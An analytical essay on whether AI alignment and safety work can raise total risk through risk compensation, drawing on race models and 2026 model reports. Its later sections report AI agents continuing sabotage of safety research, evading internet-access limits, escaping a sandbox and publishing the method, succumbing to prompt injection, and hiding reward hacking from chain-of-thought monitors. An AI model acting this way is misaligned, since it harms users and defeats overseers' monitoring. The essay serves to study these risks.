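Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition over AI, built an online tool to explore a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues. In this safety-performance tradeoff model, a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough lets every developer offer the same performance at lower risk, but competition can lead them to raise performance until the risk is as high as before.

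A stripped-down race shows how this can happen. Two developers choose how capable to make their models. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and the winner's model causes a disaster with a probability equal to its performance divided by the level of safety, *S*. Nothing is worth having except winning without a disaster. A developer that chooses performance *p* against a rival that chooses *q* therefore expects

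*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *p*/*S*)

When both developers make their best choice, *p* = *q* = *S*/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three however large *S* is. With five developers instead of two, the chance is 44 per cent. A developer with no rival would take no risk in this example, since it would win anyway.

Better safety begins to help once developers cannot raise performance any further, or can do so only at enormous cost. If the most they can reach is 2, the two-developer race gives these results:

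| Safety (*S*) | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 24 | 2 | 8% |

A small improvement, from 3 to 6, does not reduce the danger, but a large one does. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research helps most when developers don't care about safety, because they are already building the most capable systems they can and so can't respond by taking more risk. Moderately careful developers can still take more risk in response.

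This outcome leaves the risk unchanged rather than raising it. Modeling Cooperation reports that total risk can rise in Trager's model, but only under restrictive assumptions about how developers compete and how widely a safety improvement applies, and considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself could increase the danger by helping developers build more capable systems, which would raise the limit on performance.

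Safety measures can also backfire when developers work together rather than compete. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies share the revenue. In the model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the adapter can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

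The simplest version of their model, in which customers pay only for safety, shows why. Suppose each point of safety in the final product earns each company $2 million, and that *x* points of a company's own safety work cost it *x*² million. Without a rule, each company does one point of work and the product reaches a safety level of 2. Now a regulator requires the adapter's product to reach 1.6. The creator can do nothing, knowing that the adapter must make up the difference:

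| Rule | Creator's work | Adapter's work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3m | $3m |
| Product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.2m | $0.64m |
| Creator must do 1.2, product must reach 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36m | $3.36m |

The revenue split is fixed in these figures, but in the full model the companies bargain over it. The last row illustrates Laufer and colleagues' more hopeful finding that suitable rules for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. Each company gains from the other's safety work, but neither would do as much of it without a rule that binds both.

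The remedy that backfires here is a regulation rather than an alignment technique, and it backfires because one company cuts its own safety work, not because anyone builds a more powerful model. But the same thing could happen if a developer spends less on safety because outside researchers are doing the work for free.

### How much restraint is there to lose?

Better safety can make developers less restrained only if they are holding back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that they were. If developers are going nearly as fast as they can, and always will, safety work simply reduces risk. The commenter thought a more realistic worry was a later period in which everybody is holding back and earlier safety research has made them less afraid. Trammell largely agreed that there was not much restraint yet, but thought there was a good chance that would change.

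In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, which the company said it did "at a real competitive cost". At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft.

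That is direct evidence for the first half of the worry. Anthropic would presumably have started training in November if its alignment techniques and security had been better then. But the delay was about six weeks, so better alignment techniques could not have brought the start forward by more than that.

The break-even rule shows how much an earlier release matters. Suppose that without a technique, developers would release a model a year before anyone solved its remaining problems, and that the technique makes them release it three months earlier still. People are exposed for 15 months instead of 12, or 1.25 times as long, so the technique reduces total risk if it cuts the monthly danger by more than a fifth. If it brought the release forward by ten years, exposure would be 11 times as long and the cut would have to exceed about 91 per cent. Dai's argument holds only in something like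 the second case. Nothing developers have done so far suggests they would hold a model back for that long, though governments might one day make them.

### Limits on capability

Limiting how capable models may be would address the problem directly, because developers could no longer respond to better safety by building more powerful systems.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, better alignment alone could not justify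 unlimited power.

But Altman also said that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, which would allow risk compensation again. In Trammell's model, the risk never falls if a rule lets capability double whenever safety doubles. If safety starts at 2 and capability at 1, the chance of survival stays at 61 per cent under that rule. It rises to 69 per cent if safety doubles but the rule lets capability rise only by half. For the risk to fall, the limits therefore have to rise more slowly than safety does, and confidence is a poor guide for setting them if people overestimate safety.

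OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had argued for this metric eight days earlier. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although this helped competitors, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

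Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write programs, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers could easily game it. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not restrict.

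As with the ventilated cigarette, developers could meet the limit on the test and get the capability some other way. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has been rising about half as fast as capability overall (between 35 and 75 per cent as fast, allowing for uncertainty). If the leading developers' models behave similarly, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less if developers moved their effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

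Slower progress would still give safety research time to catch up. The larger weakness is enforcement. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. If only careful developers observed the limit, reckless ones would again pull ahead.

### Hidden problems and honest measurement

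Dai instead proposed making hidden problems visible. On Dai's premises, this is almost as good as solving them, because leaders who see a serious problem will delay the model's release until someone fixes the problem. It is also less likely to speed up a release than solving problems that are already visible.

When several readers asked for examples of hidden problems, Dai listed those Dai had tried over the years to make easier to see, only some of which had since become widely understood. But researchers can overlook obscure problems as easily as leaders can, so it is hard to know where to direct the effort. A hidden problem also becomes visible once enough people understand it, and by Dai's reasoning, solving it may then do harm if other hidden problems remain. Above all, the plan depends on leaders waiting to release a model until the problems they can see are solved. If they will release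 it anyway, showing them more problems achieves little, and it would be better to solve whichever problems are most dangerous.

Better measurement of risk is more promising because it helps under more assumptions. The commenter who questioned how much developers were holding back thought that much technical safety research already does this, by giving developers a common picture of how dangerous their models are. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each will release its model if it thinks the chance is below 5 per cent. If their estimates are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 per cent, the developer with the lowest estimate will release its model, even though the average estimate is correct. If better tests bring all the estimates to between 9 and 11 per cent, none of the developers will release.

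Another commenter suggested telling people when they overestimate what a safety measure has achieved. That would have helped smokers of low-tar cigarettes. Trammell agreed, and had already listed tests of dangerous abilities among the ways to reduce risk without making it safer to push models further. Accurate measurement does not always make people more cautious, since it may show that a model is safer than they feared. Nor will it stop a developer who knows the danger and accepts it because most of the harm would fall on others. But it corrects the false belief in safety that allows a nearly useless remedy to do harm.

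### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In his letter (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that the companies had given safety research a lower priority while they raced towards AI that improves itself, that none of them was ready to build such systems safely, and that regulation was unlikely to arrive in time. The letter mostly rests on these reasons rather than on the idea that alignment work is making things worse.

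Bengio comes close to the subject in one sentence, where he wrote that safety efforts at the companies were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model "easier to ship". He thinks safety work loses out when it gets in the way of a release, which is nearly the reverse of Dai's worry that it can help a company release its next model.

Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave similar reasons. Benton thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety because falling behind would harm it too much. Somebody who believes that would normally want more alignment research, and might leave to do it elsewhere or to press for rules that bind every company.

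Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. He acknowledged that staff at the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. If they leave and the companies release the same models on the same dates, those models may be less safe. Their departure would reduce risk only if it slowed the companies down, strengthened regulation, or let them do more useful work elsewhere.

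## What the record of released models shows

Most arguments that better alignment could raise total risk concern AI that nobody has built yet. But people already give AI agents real work, and the agents sometimes do damage, so early signs might be visible. Better alignment would backfire if people gave better-behaved models so much more work, or so much riskier work, that total harm rose. Developers have published a good deal about misbehaviour in tests, less about how people use the models, and very little about total harm.

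### Misbehaviour in developers' tests

In April 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the system card, the new model did better on all but two of the more than 40 kinds of behaviour that an automated audit scored. Signs of misaligned goals rose very slightly. The model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which makes the good scores a little less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

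The older models also did better on another test. Anthropic gave each model a task in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research in small ways, and checked whether the model would continue undermining it. Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an early version of Mythos Preview and 7 per cent for a later one. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions did not match its written reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

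Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's training. The model tried to get around limits on its internet access in about one episode in 2,000, and succeeded in about one in 10,000. Ordinary use differs from training, but the same success rate would still produce about 1,000 successes in ten million tasks.

In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless or destructive actions much less often than Opus 4.7, and let flawed code go unreported much less often than any earlier model. But it was somewhat easier to hijack by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice.

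Harm rates also differ between companies. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against several agents. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models with an automatic safety check on, while 5.8 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its check.

The harm rate seems to be falling on most of Anthropic's measures, but not all. These tests cover only a few models, and a test built to provoke bad behaviour can't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

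### Delegation and supervision

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on the user's computer. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of work by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week on it.

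Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A typical run still lasted about 45 seconds.

Supervision also changed with experience. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. According to the study, Claude Code required approval for each action unless users changed the setting, so some experienced users may simply have taken time to change it.

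Having users approve every step may not protect people much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but users do push back when they are paying attention, and they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

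To test users' attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but that does not easily explain the decline within a session.

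### Replacing the user's approval

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user checks risky actions. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual customers and small teams.

Auto mode provides two real figures for the break-even rule. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how much harm each one did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

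That is a 62 per cent cut, so use would have to rise to about 2.6 times its former level to offset it. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. If their use of the agent rose by the same proportion, total serious harm fell to just under half its former level (1.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.48).

This rough calculation assumes that safety systems flag the same share of sessions in both modes and that people do the same kind of work in both. Users who chose auto mode may already have been more careful. They may also hand over riskier jobs because they know that something is checking, and a count of code changes would not show this. Still, a modest error would not reverse the result, because activity would have to grow more than six times as much as Anthropic reported to cancel the benefit.

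Auto mode is also being compared with typical users, who approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been checking every action carefully.

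### The mountain guide

Auto mode is a safeguard around a model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is about the alignment of the model itself, and comes closer to the claim of backfire. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin, but added that it probably "poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

Anthropic compared this to mountain guiding. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

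Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that a model might, on its own initiative, do something inside an organisation that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as tampering with safety research. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic reached this judgement by considering how likely the model was to attempt such a thing and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Nobody can check the judgement against a count of past harms.

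The system card gives three reasons why a more capable model is riskier. The model can do more damage when it acts badly, and it often works in ways that are harder for a person to follow. People also have a reason to give it more access and watch it less, because it can do more on its own.

Greater ability would make a model more dangerous even if nobody had improved its alignment, so it can't count as a backfire of alignment techniques. Only the extra trust that better alignment earns can count. As an illustration, suppose a new model's greater ability makes each failure three times as severe, and better alignment halves the chance of failure. Without the alignment work, the new model would be three times as risky as the old one. The result then depends on how much more people use the model because it is better aligned:

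| Growth in use due to better alignment | Risk compared with the old model | Risk compared with the new model without the alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 50% lower |
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 25% lower |
| 2 times | 3 times | the same |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 50% higher |

In every row, the new model is both better aligned and riskier than the old one, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. The last row is the only one in which alignment increases the risk it was meant to reduce.

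There is some evidence that better alignment increased trust. Anthropic wrote that it had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in Mythos Preview and had therefore used it quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. But reliability depends partly on ability, and Anthropic did not estimate how much less it would have used an equally capable model with worse alignment.

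The Claude Code figures also suggest that trust contributed to longer runs. If greater ability were the only reason, run length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. It rose smoothly instead, which the researchers took as a sign that people were not yet using all the independence that existing models could handle. However, people can come to trust a tool by learning what it is good at, even if its alignment has not improved. Improvements to Claude Code itself could also lengthen runs between model releases.

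### What the disclosed incidents can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in 2026 in which their agents left test environments, entered other organisations' systems or worked around restrictions. OpenAI's cases included the break-in at Hugging Face. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview was told to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

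Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to models being too eager to finish a task, and says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

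A list of incidents cannot show whether agents are becoming more or less dangerous to use unless it also gives the number of tasks. Suppose a developer discloses 10 incidents in a year when its agents did a million tasks, and 30 the next year. The number of incidents per task fell by 70 per cent if the agents did ten million tasks in the second year, but rose by half if they did only two million.

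Even the number of incidents is uncertain. A developer that looks harder will find more of them, just as more inquests turned up more deaths in the coalfields. The harm in each incident can also vary widely. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, while an unwanted deletion may take a minute to undo. Several of the best-known incidents happened during testing or internal use, so dividing the total by the number of customer tasks would give a meaningless rate.

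### When training hides the problem

Developers often judge a model partly by its written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. As with machine-measured tar, that text can improve even when the model's behavior does not.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this. The problem was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

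| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | baseline | 26% higher |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | baseline | 61% lower |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the first and third measures cover the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it later took 126, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46.

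In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, since a model may find more of them as training continues anyway. The run was also not part of the training of any model that Google released.

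OpenAI had reported the same danger in March 2025 in the paper *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning). Light pressure on the reasoning made agents more capable and better aligned, but with too much pressure they learned to hide their intentions and still took shortcuts at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour in training to keep the reasoning informative.

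This has also affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned Anthropic's current models are, and that later models trained with help from the affected ones could partly inherit the habit. It also points out that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning. The accidents therefore weaken, but don't disprove, the claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model so far.

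Checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour could backfire if the misbehaviour stays hidden and people give the model more freedom because its reasoning looks clean. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

### Simulated groups of agents

A set of simulations published in March 2026 seems at first to show backfire directly. For *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, ran 1,584 simulated conversations among groups of AI agents. The title compares alignment to illness caused by medical treatment. Some agents in each group received extra instructions to behave ethically. Fukui then scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", which covers behaviour such as suppressing dissent.

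The first study used 150 simulations of ten-agent groups. Giving more of the agents the ethical instructions lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English, a very large improvement, but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". A second study covered 16 languages. The instructions lowered the index in eight of them and had no effect or raised it in the other eight. The instructions also increased what Fukui calls internal dissociation in 15 of the 16 languages, by analogy with patients who talk about their behaviour with insight but don't change it.

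In a third study, agents told to think as individuals became the main source of the trouble. The last study repeated the test on three models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

The simulations are a good reason to test safety measures in more languages than English, but they are weak evidence about alignment in general. Fukui added instructions to the agents' prompts and did not change the models' training, and none of the models was among the most capable available in 2026. The Japanese result in the first study was only moderately strong statistically. If the instructions had no effect, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of a difference at least that large. The index also scores conversations between simulated characters, and nobody knows how it relates to harm outside them.

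Fukui compares the reversal to Wilde's theory that drivers restore a fixed level of risk, for example by speeding up after fastening a seat belt. But in the simulations, nobody relied on the agents more or gave them more dangerous work because they seemed safe. If the instructions did harm, they did it by making the agents behave worse, which is more like a medicine's bad side effect.

### The missing data

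To show that alignment techniques had backfired, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents do, what access they have, how closely people check them, and how much harm results, including harm that nobody reported at the time. They would also need a comparison that separates the effects of better alignment from those of greater ability.

Successive models could provide one comparison. Opus 4.8 was only moderately more capable than Opus 4.7 but took far fewer reckless actions. If customers who switched to the newer model gave it much more access within a few months, and serious harm rose more among them than among similar customers who kept the older one, that would be evidence of backfire. Auto mode offers another comparison, because Anthropic switched individuals and small teams to it in August 2026 but at first left it optional for its largest customers. Researchers could compare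 how total harm changed in the two groups, as they did with states that passed seat belt laws at different times.

Developers hold most of these data. They can count tasks and see which permissions people grant, though privacy rules limit what they can study. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, for example, used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. Developers know much less about what happens afterwards. If an agent damages a company's database, the company knows roughly what the repair cost, but it may never tell the developer and has little reason to tell the public.
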